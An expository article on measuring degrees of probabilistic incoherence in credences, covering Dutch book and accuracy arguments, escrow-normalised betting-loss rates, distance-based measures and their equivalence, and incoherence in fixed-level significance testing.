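# Degrees of Incoherence and the Case for Approximately Coherent Credences

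## Probabilistic coherence and why real reasoners fall short of it

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55 in it. According to probabilism, the standard view in Bayesian philosophy and statistics, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. Credences are coherent if they obey these laws and incoherent otherwise. Hardly anyone with a normal range of opinions is coherent, so this distinction puts careful forecasters in the same class as very confused reasoners. Since the 1990s, philosophers and statisticians have tried to measure degrees of incoherence with a number that is zero for coherent credences and grows as credences depart further from coherence. They have also asked whether people who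 cannot be fully coherent have any reason to be less incoherent.

### Credences, possible worlds and coherence

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in a proposition q and 0.6 in its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1. The agent's credences sum to 1.1, so they are incoherent.

The general definition is easiest to see geometrically. A possible world is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to all the propositions under consideration. If the only propositions are q and not-q, there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where 1 means true, 0 means false, and q is listed first. The agent's credence function, which assigns a credence to each proposition the agent has opinions about, is (0.5, 0.6). A weighted average of the two worlds, with weight a on the first and 1 − a on the second, is (a, 1 − a). Its entries sum to 1, and every coherent pair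 has this form. On a graph, the coherent pairs form the line segment between the two worlds, and (0.5, 0.6) lies just off it.

The same holds for any finite number of propositions. A credence function is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of possible worlds, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* and credit the result to Bruno de Finetti. The weights are the probabilities of the worlds, and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, illustrates this with three propositions of which exactly one must be true. The worlds are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent credences fill the triangle with these points as its corners.

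Credences are coherent if they can be extended to a full probability function, so the definition applies even to an agent who has no opinion about some propositions. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, illustrate this with the weather. A person's credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must sum to their credence in "rainy". If the person also has a credence in "warm", then "warm" plus "rainy" minus "warm and rainy" cannot exceed 1, because the result is the probability of "warm or rainy". This constraint applies even if the person has never thought about "warm or rainy".

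### The Dutch book theorem

De Finetti's first argument for coherence treats credences as prices. An agent with credence 0.5 in q regards 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if q is true. The agent will buy or sell the ticket at that price, and an opponent chooses which.

The agent with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q buys one ticket on each from the opponent, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent collects $1 and loses 10 cents whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money in every possible world. If the credences had summed to less than 1, the opponent would have bought the two tickets instead of selling them.

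In general, let c_i be the agent's credence in proposition i, and let w_i be 1 if that proposition is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The opponent picks a stake s_i for each proposition, positive if the agent buys the bet and negative if the agent sells it. The agent's net gain in world w is the sum of s_i(w_i − c_i) over all propositions. By de Finetti's theorem, some choice of stakes makes this sum negative in every world if and only if the credences are incoherent.

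Both halves have short proofs. If the credences are coherent, they are a weighted average of the worlds. When the agent's net result is averaged over the worlds with the same weights, each w_i averages to c_i, so every term is zero and so is the total. Numbers whose weighted average is zero cannot all be negative, so no Dutch book exists. If the credences are incoherent, they form a point outside the region of weighted averages, and a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates the point from the region. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the stakes. For (0.5, 0.6) the direction is (1, 1), so the agent buys one ticket of each kind.

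Most incoherence is harder to see than a pair of credences that sums to 1.1. Finger's *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. Studies find each gene in 60% of patients. So for each of the three pairs of genes, the doctor is certain that a given patient has at least one gene of the pair. The doctor also has credence 0.6 in the presence of each gene. Any five of these six credences are coherent together, but all six are not, because patients with at least two genes each must have an average of at least 2 genes, and three genes at 60% give an average of 1.8. In the example, the doctor buys a $1 ticket on each certainty at full price and sells a $1 ticket on each gene for 60 cents. The doctor loses 20 cents if the patient has one or two of the genes, and $1.20 if the patient has none or all three.

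### The accuracy argument

According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti worried that under the betting criterion an agent might choose prices based on the opponent's likely moves, so that the prices would no longer reveal the agent's credences. He therefore proposed a second criterion that involves no opponent and is based on the distance between credences and the truth.

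His measure is now known as the Brier score: the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values. Lower is better. One credence function accuracy-dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world, and the credences 0.45 in q and 0.55 in not-q do this to the original pair:

| Credences in q and not-q | Brier score if q is true | Brier score if q is false |
|---|---|---|
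| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The gain is tiny, but the agent can be sure of it without knowing anything about q.

The Brier score is one of many scoring rules, which are formulas for the inaccuracy of a credence once the truth is known. Suppose a rule assigns penalty s(1, x) to credence x in a truth and s(0, x) to credence x in a falsehood. The rule is strictly proper if, for every probability p, the expected penalty p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x) is lowest only at x = p. Under such a rule, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 from keeping it and 0.2425 from moving to 0.65, and so has no reason to move. If the penalty were the absolute difference between credence and truth value, the expected penalties would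 be 0.48 and 0.47. Anyone with a credence of 0.6 would then expect to do better with 0.65, and better still with 1. Measures of this kind are usually excluded because they make moderate credences self-undermining.

The standard accuracy theorem concerns an agent with credences in finitely many propositions. It measures inaccuracy by adding up a continuous, strictly proper score over those propositions. ("Continuous" means that a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump.) Under these conditions:

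- if a credence function is incoherent, some coherent credence function accuracy-dominates it;
- if a credence function is coherent, no other credence function accuracy-dominates it, or even matches it in every world.

De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, Joyce built a philosophical defence of probabilism on a related result in 1998, and Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous strictly proper rule. Both clauses matter because, if coherent credences could also be dominated, domination would be no special objection to incoherent ones.

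Some of the mathematical conditions have since turned out to be stronger than necessary. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pettigrew, Nielsen and Pruss showed that the score need not be a sum over propositions, though their theorem still assumes continuity. Continuity is harder to give up, because Schervish and colleagues construct a discontinuous strictly proper rule under which no coherent credence function dominates a particular incoherent one.

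Getting from the theorem to probabilism takes two further premises. The first is that a rational agent does not hold credences that some alternative is certain to beat. Joyce regards this as close to a condition on the choice of scoring rule, since anyone who is happy to hold dominated credences must think the rule has missed something of value. The second is that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences better or worse as credences. The argument depends heavily on this second premise. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. The evidence supports 0.5 in each, but that pair does not dominate the agent's, because its penalty is 0.50 against 0.41 if the coin lands tails. The pair 0.45 and 0.55 does dominate, but it lowers the one credence the agent had right. If fit with the evidence counted separately from accuracy, it would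 be unclear that the dominating pair was better overall. Joyce calls accuracy an overriding value and leaves room for others beside it, whereas the argument in its purest form admits accuracy alone.

### Why coherence is out of reach

A logical truth has the value 1 in every possible world, and any weighted average of 1s is 1. Coherence therefore requires credence 1 in every logical truth, however complex, and, on the usual treatment, in every mathematical truth. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic example in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). A person asked to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, although this would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize".

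Suppose that a reasoner who has not computed a particular digit of pi gives credence 0.1 to each of its ten possible values. These credences are incoherent, even though they sum to 1 and most people would consider them the only sensible ones. The digit has the same value in every possible world, so the only coherent credences are 1 for that value and 0 for the other nine. An opponent who knows the digit can sell the reasoner the nine losing $1 tickets for 90 cents. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) gives the example of the sixth decimal digit, which is 2, so any other expectation for it is incoherent. Savage wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the effort of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Hacking noted that the difficulty is entirely general and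 applies as much to logical consequence as to pi.

Coherence also constrains how opinions about contingent matters fit together, and these constraints can take a lot of computation to check. With n basic propositions there can be up to 2^n possible worlds, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Some algorithms avoid listing them all and succeed on many problems. But Finger explains that deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even for some sets of propositions whose logical consistency is easy to check.

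In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) give a more everyday estimate. A person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each has 3,000 beliefs, which make 4,498,500 pairs. They say that checking every pair, at one second each, would take more than six years of eight-hour days. It would actually take about 156 such days, which is still more than anyone will spend. Their estimate also leaves out work, because checking pairs is not enough. Every pair of the doctor's six credences about the three genes would pass, and so would every group of five, even though the six together are incoherent.

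### Two objections and Zynda's reply

One objection to coherence as a standard relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". People are obliged to follow a rule only if they are able to, and nobody is able to have coherent credences about everything, so nobody is obliged to have them. Probabilists can give up the claim that people are obliged to be coherent and still keep coherence as a standard of evaluation. On this view, incoherent credences are less than fully rational, even though nobody is to blame for having them.

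That reply faces the objection that the standard is irrelevant to people like us. If almost everyone fails it almost all of the time, calling a particular person irrational conveys almost nothing about them. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with rounding, which can make coherent probabilities incoherent whether they are rounded to two decimal places or ten. Three equally likely outcomes at 0.33 each sum to 0.99, and at ten decimal places they sum to 0.9999999999. Dividing credences only into coherent and incoherent puts both sets in the same class as credences of 0.9 in each of the three outcomes.

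Lyle Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, responded to the challenge as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had pressed it. He conceded that coherence is not an absolute requirement, but argued that an unattainable ideal can still guide people if it comes with a structure that makes sense of better and worse approximations to it. His analogy is a machinist who receives an order for a cylindrical part. No lathe will ever turn a perfect cylinder, but the machinist and the customer can still use the specification to rank the parts. The machinist also has a conditional obligation to make rounder parts as the equipment improves, and the workshop has a reason to improve the equipment. Zynda holds that coherence plays the same role for a thinker whose abilities might improve.

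The analogy answers the "ought" implies "can" objection well, since a conditional obligation doesn't require anything impossible. It does not yet answer the irrelevance objection, because the probabilist still has to supply equivalents of two things the machinist has. The machinist has instruments that measure how far a part is from being a cylinder, and a known reason to prefer the rounder part, which is that it fits the rest of the machine and wears more slowly.

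The first task is to define "closer to coherent." Zynda proposed his own ordering, and the two arguments for coherence each suggest a measure, either the size of the guaranteed loss or the distance from the coherent credences. Both measures need refining. A betting measure has to correct for the size of the bets, because the 10-cent loss becomes a $10 loss if the opponent sells a hundred tickets of each kind. The result of a distance measure depends on which distance is used.

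The other task is to show that credences closer to coherence are better. The accuracy theorem guarantees that for each incoherent credence function, some coherent one is more accurate in every world, but it does not compare incoherent functions with each other. It gives an agent with credences of 0.9 in q and 0.9 in not-q a reason to become coherent, but does not by itself support moving to 0.5 and 0.6, which are closer to coherence but still incoherent.

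## Measuring incoherence by guaranteed betting losses

The raw loss from a Dutch book grows with the stakes even when the agent's credences stay the same, so it cannot serve as a measure of incoherence. Investors face a similar problem with profit, since $10 is a large profit on an investment of $20 and a trivial one on $20,000, so they divide profit by the money they tied up. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 1998) treats a Dutch book the same way. It divides the guaranteed loss by the escrow, an amount that stands for the money at risk in the bets, and the resulting rate is the degree of incoherence.

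They had two applications in mind. In financial markets, inconsistent prices let a trader make a riskless profit (arbitrage), and the rate measures how good the opportunity is. In statistics, some standard procedures do not fit any coherent credences, and the rate measures how badly they fail to. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, mention an earlier framework, published by Robert Nau in 1989, that includes one of their rates as a special case. Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, gives a more general motive. Becoming coherent is often expensive, and agents with limited money can decide better whether to do so if they know what fraction of that money an opponent could take.

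### The escrow

For any Dutch book, let G be the agent's guaranteed loss, meaning the smallest loss in any possible world, and let e be the escrow. The rate is H = G/e. The agent's degree of incoherence is the highest rate among all Dutch books that can be made against the agent. If the agent is coherent, no Dutch book exists and the degree is zero.

Everything now depends on e. Seidenfeld and colleagues impose seven conditions on it:

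1. The escrow for a single bet is the most that the player can lose on it.
2. The escrow for several bets depends only on the escrows of the individual bets.
3. Multiplying every individual escrow by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number.
4. The order of the bets makes no difference.
5. Raising one bet's escrow never lowers the total, and a tiny change in it never makes the total jump.
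6. A bet that carries no escrow adds nothing to the total.
7. The total is never more than the sum of the individual escrows.

Condition 3 removes the effect of the stakes. If the opponent sells a hundred tickets of each kind instead of one, G and e both become a hundred times larger, so H stays the same.

The other conditions require the total to be at least the largest individual escrow and at most the sum of the escrows. The lower bound holds because the total equals a single escrow when the rest are zero (condition 6) and cannot fall when the others increase (condition 5). Condition 7 gives the upper bound. Both the maximum and the sum satisfy the conditions, as do some functions in between, such as the square root of the sum of the squares. For a given book, the sum gives the lowest rate and the maximum gives the highest.

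### Whose money is at risk

A bet puts two people's money at risk, usually in different amounts. Someone who buys a $1 ticket at price p can lose p, and the seller can lose 1 − p. When the agent pays 50 cents for the ticket on q and 60 cents for the ticket on not-q, the agent can lose 50 cents on one and 60 cents on the other. The opponent can lose 50 cents and 40 cents. The guaranteed loss is 10 cents whichever way one counts, but there are three ways to normalise it:

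- The guaranteed rate of loss divides by the agent's exposure, which is $1.10 if the individual escrows are added. The rate is 1/11, or about 0.09.
- The guaranteed rate of gain divides by the opponent's exposure of $0.90. The rate is 1/9, or about 0.11.
- The neutral rate divides by the stakes, which are the amounts the tickets pay out, and takes neither player's side. The stakes add up to $2, so the rate is 0.05.

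The rate of loss is the share of the money an agent puts up that is certain to be lost, and it can't exceed 1 when escrows are added across bets. The rate of gain is the opponent's guaranteed return on the money they risk, and it has no upper limit. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in both q and not-q, and buys a $1 ticket on each for a total of $1.80. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the opponent keeps 80 cents after risking 10 cents on each ticket. The rate of gain is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the rate of loss is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

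The neutral rate drops the first condition, since a stake is not the most that either player can lose. Its advantage appears when a single credence is incoherent by itself. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.1 to a false claim about a digit of pi. A $1 ticket on the claim is worthless in every possible world, so the agent who pays 10 cents for it loses all 10 cents, and the rate of loss is 1. The rate of loss is also 1 if the credence is 0.0001, because the agent loses the entire hundredth of a cent paid for the ticket. The rate therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the credence rises above zero. The neutral rate is 0.1 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, and it never jumps. For this reason, Seidenfeld and colleagues use the neutral viewpoint for people who do not know every logical and mathematical truth, and they later based a proposal about mathematical uncertainty on it.

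### Partitions

A partition is a set of propositions, or cells, of which exactly one must be true. The three authors found the exact best Dutch book for credences in a partition. Suppose each credence lies between 0 and 1, so none is incoherent by itself, and let t be their sum.

If t is more than 1, the opponent sells the agent a $1 ticket on every cell. The agent pays t and collects $1 on the one winning ticket, for a net loss of t − 1. The agent's exposure is the price t, so the rate of loss is (t − 1)/t.

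If t is less than 1, the opponent buys a $1 ticket on every cell instead. The agent receives t and pays out $1, for a loss of 1 − t. The agent risks 1 minus the price on each ticket sold, or n − t in total for n cells. The rate of loss is therefore (1 − t)/(n − t).

No other choice of stakes gives a higher rate of loss, and if no credence is zero, only equal stakes give the highest rate. The two formulas treat excess and shortfall differently when there are many cells. With ten cells, credences that total 1.1 have a rate of loss of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, while credences that total 0.9 have a rate of 0.1/9.1, or about 0.01. The agent loses 10 cents in both cases, but selling ten cheap tickets risks much larger losses than buying them does.

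The rate of gain behaves differently, as the authors show with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three cells, which total 1.5. If the opponent sells all three tickets, the agent loses 50 cents on an exposure of $1.50, so the rate of loss is 1/3. The opponent's exposure is 40 + 30 + 80 cents, also $1.50, so the rate of gain is 1/3 too. But the opponent can do better by selling only the first two tickets. These bring in $1.30 and pay out at most $1, so the opponent gains at least 30 cents on an exposure of only 70. The rate of gain rises to 3/7, or about 0.43.

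The two players' best books differ because the third ticket, which sells for 20 cents and might pay out $1, puts different amounts of their money at risk. For the opponent, it adds 20 cents to the guaranteed gain and 80 cents to the exposure, a return of 1/4, which is worse than the 3/7 from the other two tickets. For the agent, it adds 20 cents to both the guaranteed loss and the exposure, a ratio of 1, so the rate of loss rises from 3/13 to 1/3. Any ticket the agent buys in a book like this adds equally to both, so the book that maximises the rate of loss covers every cell.

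The opponent can also use this comparison to decide when to stop adding tickets. The opponent orders the cells from the highest credence to the lowest and adds tickets until the credences in the first k cells total at least 1 + (k − 1) times the next credence. In the example, the first two credences total 1.3, so the third ticket is worth selling only if its credence is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, it earns 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, the same rate as the first two tickets together. Credences of 0.5 in each of three cells also total 1.5 and have the same rate of loss, 1/3, but the opponent needs all three tickets to guarantee a gain, and the rate of gain is 1/3.

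When the credences total less than 1, the opponent is now the buyer and must buy a ticket on every cell to be sure of holding the winning one. The rate of gain is then (1 − t)/t.

Schervish and colleagues also explain the opponent's choices with coherent credences. They take a coherent credence function and add a probability ε that it is completely wrong, in which case anything might happen. Statisticians call this an ε-contamination model. If a cell has credence p in the original function, its probability could now be as high as (1 − ε)p + ε. Credences of 0.5 in each of three cells are exactly these upper limits when the original credences are 1/3 each and ε is 1/4. Matching 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 with the same ε would require a negative original credence in the third cell, which is impossible. The opponent can at best match the first two, with original credences of 3/7, 4/7 and 0 and an ε of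 0.3. The upper limit for the third cell is then 0.3, so an opponent with these opinions would not sell a ticket on it for 20 cents. In both examples the rate of gain equals ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/3 in the first and 3/7 in the second. The rate of gain can therefore also be read as the amount of doubt that someone would have to add to a coherent opinion to arrive at the agent's prices.

### Neutral/sum and neutral/max

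Most later work uses the neutral viewpoint, with one of the two extreme ways to combine the stakes. If s_i is the stake on proposition i and |s_i| is its size, ignoring whether the agent buys or sells, the two measures are the highest values that the opponent can reach for these ratios:

- neutral/sum: guaranteed loss divided by the sum of all the |s_i|
- neutral/max: guaranteed loss divided by the largest |s_i|

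For credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q, equal stakes are best for the opponent under both measures. If the opponent sells the agent a $1 ticket on each, the agent pays $1.10 and gets $1 back, a guaranteed loss of 10 cents. Neutral/sum is therefore 0.10/2 = 0.05 and neutral/max is 0.10/1 = 0.1. Raising the ticket on q to $1.10 would cut the guaranteed loss to 5 cents, because the agent would pay $1.15 and get $1.10 back if q were true. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* works through a case where the credences are too low, 0.2 in each of heads and tails. The opponent buys both $1 tickets for 40 cents and collects $1, so neutral/sum is 0.6/2 = 0.3. If both credences rise to some x below 0.5, neutral/sum falls to (1 − 2x)/2.

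The table applies all four measures to these and some other credences in partitions. The rates of loss and gain use the sum of the individual escrows.

| Credences | Rate of loss | Rate of gain | Neutral/sum | Neutral/max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.444 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
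| 0.33 in each of three cells | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 in each of three cells | 0.630 | 5.667 | 0.567 | 1.7 |
| 0.09 in each of ten cells | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

All four measures rate credences of 0.33 in each of three cells, a rounding error, as far less incoherent than credences of 0.9 in each. Simply classifying both as incoherent would miss this difference. The measures compare closer cases differently. The first and last rows have the same neutral/max and the same rate of gain, because both agents lose 10 cents on $1 tickets and the opponent risks 90 cents to win it. But neutral/sum is five times as high in the first row, because it divides the same loss by two $1 stakes instead of ten.

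That averaging is a weakness if the aim is to measure an agent's total incoherence. Neutral/sum depends only on the opponent's most efficient book, so a second, equally bad inconsistency elsewhere in the agent's credences leaves it unchanged. This is known as the swamping problem. Neutral/sum is still used in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which measures the incoherence of the probabilities that AI systems state by the profit an opponent can guarantee per unit of total stake. Neutral/sum and neutral/max can also be calculated without any bets, because each equals a kind of distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved this in 2015 for the largest sure loss under a cap on each stake, which amounts to neutral/max when the caps are equal.

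### Separate buying and selling prices

So far the agent has been willing to buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Real dealers rarely do this, and the three authors' general definition allows the agent to set a highest buying price and a higher lowest selling price for each ticket. The agent then refuses any bet at a price in between. Suppose the agent would buy a ticket on q for up to 45 cents and sell one for at least 55, and would buy a ticket on not-q for up to 55 cents and sell one for at least 65. This agent is safe from a Dutch book. The two buying prices total exactly $1, so an opponent who sells the agent both tickets earns nothing, and one who buys both pays $1.20 for tickets that together return $1.

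For a partition, the formula for totals above 1 uses the total of the buying prices in place of t, and the formula for totals below 1 uses the total of the selling prices. This matters in the application to statistics, where a person's choices imply the prices and each choice reveals either a buying price or a selling price, but not both.

### Significance tests at a fixed level

Researchers use a significance test to choose between a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and an alternative. A type-1 error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a type-2 error is failing to reject it when the alternative is true. For a given amount of data, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. By convention, researchers often fix the chance of a type-1 error at 0.05, whatever the sample size, and choose the test with the lowest chance of a type-2 error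 at that level.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use an example in which the data follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. The standard deviation is 1.333 with a small sample and 0.333 with a large one, a reduction that takes sixteen times as much data if the curve describes an average of independent measurements. At each sample size, a researcher who follows the convention prefers the 0.05 test to the best tests at other levels. The table compares the preferred tests with two of the others, giving the chance of a type-1 error first and a type-2 error second.

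| | Small sample | Large sample | Fair coin decides which sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred tests | 0.05, 0.814 | 0.05, 0.088 | 0.05, 0.451 |
| Rejected tests | 0.07, 0.766 | 0.03, 0.131 | 0.05, 0.449 |

If a coin flip decides which sample the researcher gets, the rejected pair of tests is better overall, with the same chance of a type-1 error and a lower chance of a type-2 error. Each preference looks harmless alone, but together they lead to a worse result. The statistician David Cox made the underlying point about mixtures of tests in 1958.

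Calculating a degree of incoherence requires bets from the researcher, but a classical statistician usually refuses to put odds on hypotheses. The bets can instead be derived from the researcher's preferences between tests. Suppose each error costs $1,000. A researcher who prefers one test to another would rather bear its expected cost, and so should agree to pay that cost in exchange for receiving the expected cost of the other test. With the small sample, the researcher gains $20 if the null hypothesis is true (receiving $70 and paying $50) and loses $48 if the alternative is true. With the large sample, the researcher loses $20 under the null and gains $43 under the alternative.

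The small-sample trade amounts to paying $48 for a ticket that pays $68 if the null hypothesis is true, or about 71 cents per dollar of payout. The large-sample trade amounts to selling a $63 ticket on the same hypothesis for $43, or about 68 cents per dollar. Anyone who buys at 71 cents and sells at 68 is open to a Dutch book. If the opponent makes the large-sample trade 1.08 times as big, the researcher loses about $1.60 whichever hypothesis is true. The most the researcher could lose on the two trades separately is $48 and $21.60, a total of $69.60, so the rate of loss for this pair is about 2%. The paper calculates such rates for many pairs of sample sizes.

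They proved a more general result in a 2002 paper. If two testing rules are not both optimal under the same prior probabilities, an opponent can find trades that the researcher should accept and that together guarantee a loss. Malinsky points out that their stated aim was to measure this incoherence, and that they did not claim it obliges scientists to change their methods. He argues that the result would not persuade a scientist who isn't already a Bayesian, because the trades rely on a multiplier, 1.08 in the example above. An opponent can make a bet 1.08 times as big, but nobody can run a test 1.08 times, and repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing. The multipliers could instead be probabilities of running each test, as with the coin flip. But then the argument relies on mixtures of tests, and some statisticians hold that only the test actually performed matters to the evidence.

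Malinsky uses the same mathematics to make a better argument that needs neither bets nor coins. A scientist who runs both experiments can add up the chances of each type of error. The preferred tests give totals of 0.10 for type-1 errors and 0.902 for type-2 errors, and the rejected ones give 0.10 and 0.897. Classical statisticians already accept that a method is preferable if it does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. This principle conflicts with the 0.05 convention when it is applied to a series of tests. The argument assumes that the relative seriousness of the two errors is the same at every sample size. The conflict could disappear if type-1 errors mattered less in large experiments, but scientists don't generally see those errors as less worrying.

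The remedy is to lower the significance level as samples grow, and Malinsky cites a 2008 paper by Scott Berry and Kert Viele that shows how to calculate a coherent schedule. He applies the same criticism to particle physics, where journals generally accept a claimed observation of a new particle only if the type-1 error chance is below about 3 in 10 million. This level is far stricter than 0.05, but many journals apply it regardless of how much data an experiment has collected. Physicists could therefore reduce their combined chances of error by adjusting the level to the amount of data, without stating a prior probability for any hypothesis.

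## Measuring incoherence by distance from the nearest coherent credences

Zynda ranks incoherent agents by comparing the coherent parts of their credence functions, without using bets or numbers. Roughly, one credence function is more coherent than another if it is coherent on every set of propositions where the other is, and on at least one further set. By this standard the doctor's six credences about the three genes rank quite high, because any five of them are coherent together.

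The ordering ignores the size of the errors, however. Suppose that two agents have opinions about q and r, which are logically unrelated:

| | q | not-q | r | not-r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.501 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Agent B is coherent on every set of propositions where agent A is, and also on q and not-q together, so B counts as more coherent on Zynda's account. But A could become coherent by lowering two credences by 0.001 each, while B's credences in r and not-r total 1.8. Zynda anticipated this problem in a footnote, noting that someone whose credences are thoroughly incoherent but everywhere numerically close to coherent ones would rate very badly on his account. He thought that numerical closeness was a separate sense of "more coherent" and that both senses were worth developing. Most later work has developed numerical closeness.

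### Four distances

To measure numerical closeness, one chooses a distance between credence functions and finds the coherent credence function that is nearest to the agent's. The degree of incoherence is the distance between the two. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give this as a general recipe, which yields a different measure for each choice of distance. Let c_i be the agent's credence in proposition i, and let c*_i be the corresponding coherent credence. Four distances appear often:

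- Absolute distance is the sum of the differences |c_i − c*_i|, ignoring their signs.
- Squared distance is the sum of (c_i − c*_i)². Its square root is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so both have the same nearest coherent credences.
- Largest-difference distance, or Chebyshev distance, is the largest single |c_i − c*_i|.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory. For each proposition it is c*_i ln(c*_i/c_i) + (1 − c*_i) ln((1 − c*_i)/(1 − c_i)), and the total is the sum over propositions. It is zero when the two credences are equal, and it has no upper limit.

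The first three distances are easy to calculate for credences of 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q. Any coherent pair has the form (a, 1 − a), so the agent must lower the credence in q by 0.5 − a and the credence in not-q by a − 0.4. These reductions add up to 0.1 whatever a is, and the distances depend only on how that 0.1 is split between the two credences. The absolute distance is 0.1 for any split in which neither credence rises. The squared distance is smallest with an equal split, which gives 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. An equal split also minimizes the largest difference, which is then 0.05.

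The choice of distance therefore affects which coherent credences are nearest, as well as the score. Under both squared and largest-difference distance, the nearest are 0.45 in heads and 0.55 in tails. Under absolute distance, all coherent pairs from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 are equally near, so the agent with the fair coin can keep the correct 0.5 in heads and lower only the credence in tails.

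### Why guaranteed losses are distances

For this agent, the absolute distance of 0.1 equals the neutral/max measure, and the largest difference of 0.05 equals the neutral/sum measure. Both equalities hold for every credence function, and the proof is short.

Suppose the opponent has chosen a stake s_i for each proposition. In world w the agent loses the sum of s_i(c_i − w_i). An average of several such losses cannot be smaller than the smallest of them, which is the guaranteed loss, and coherent credences are weighted averages of worlds. So the guaranteed loss is also the smallest value of

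sum of s_i(c_i − c*_i)

for any coherent credences c*. This turns the search for the best Dutch book into a game. The opponent picks stakes to make the sum large, and an adversary replies with coherent credences that make it small. The sum is linear in the stakes and linear in the coherent credences, and each player chooses from a bounded set that contains every weighted average of its members. For games of this kind, the minimax theorem guarantees that the order of moves makes no difference. The adversary can therefore go first and pick c*, after which the opponent knows every difference c_i − c*_i and only has to choose the best stakes:

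- If the sizes of the stakes can total at most 1, the opponent puts the whole amount on the proposition with the largest difference and wins exactly that difference.
- If each stake can be at most 1, the opponent stakes 1 on every proposition, on whichever side is profitable, and wins the sum of all the differences.

The adversary knows this in advance and picks the coherent credences that minimise the opponent's winnings. Neutral/sum is therefore the largest-difference distance to the nearest coherent credences, and neutral/max is the absolute distance. *Dutch Books for Language Models* contains this proof for stakes that total 1.

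Computer scientists arrived at the same two distances from a different starting point. A probabilistic knowledge base is a collection of probability statements from which a program draws conclusions, and its statements often conflict because they come from different experts or samples. Matthias Thimm's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures the conflict by the smallest change to the stated probabilities that makes them consistent. Critics objected that such distances had no practical meaning. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, gave them one by proving that they equal guaranteed betting losses. Their theorem covers both pairs, absolute distance with neutral/max and largest difference with neutral/sum. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives another short proof but treats the equivalence as known, crediting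 De Bona and Finger, Schervish and colleagues, and the computer scientist Nico Potyka.

The result also holds for probabilities that people state as limits rather than exact values. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, De Bona's later summary of his thesis (with the same title as Thimm's paper), shows this with an example. Experts on a disease report that at least 60% of patients have both of two symptoms, say fever and a rash, that at least 50% have fever without a rash, and that at most 80% have fever. The first two figures alone imply that at least 110% of patients have fever.

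An agent who bets on these limits will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on "fever and rash" and 50 cents for one on "fever without rash", and will sell a ticket on "fever" for 80 cents. The agent's winnings on the first two tickets always equal the payout on the third, so the agent loses 30 cents in every world. With three stakes of $1, neutral/max is 0.3 and neutral/sum is 0.1. To restore consistency, the experts must move their figures by a total of at least 0.3, for example by changing them to 50%, 40% and 90%, and at least one figure must move by 0.1 or more.

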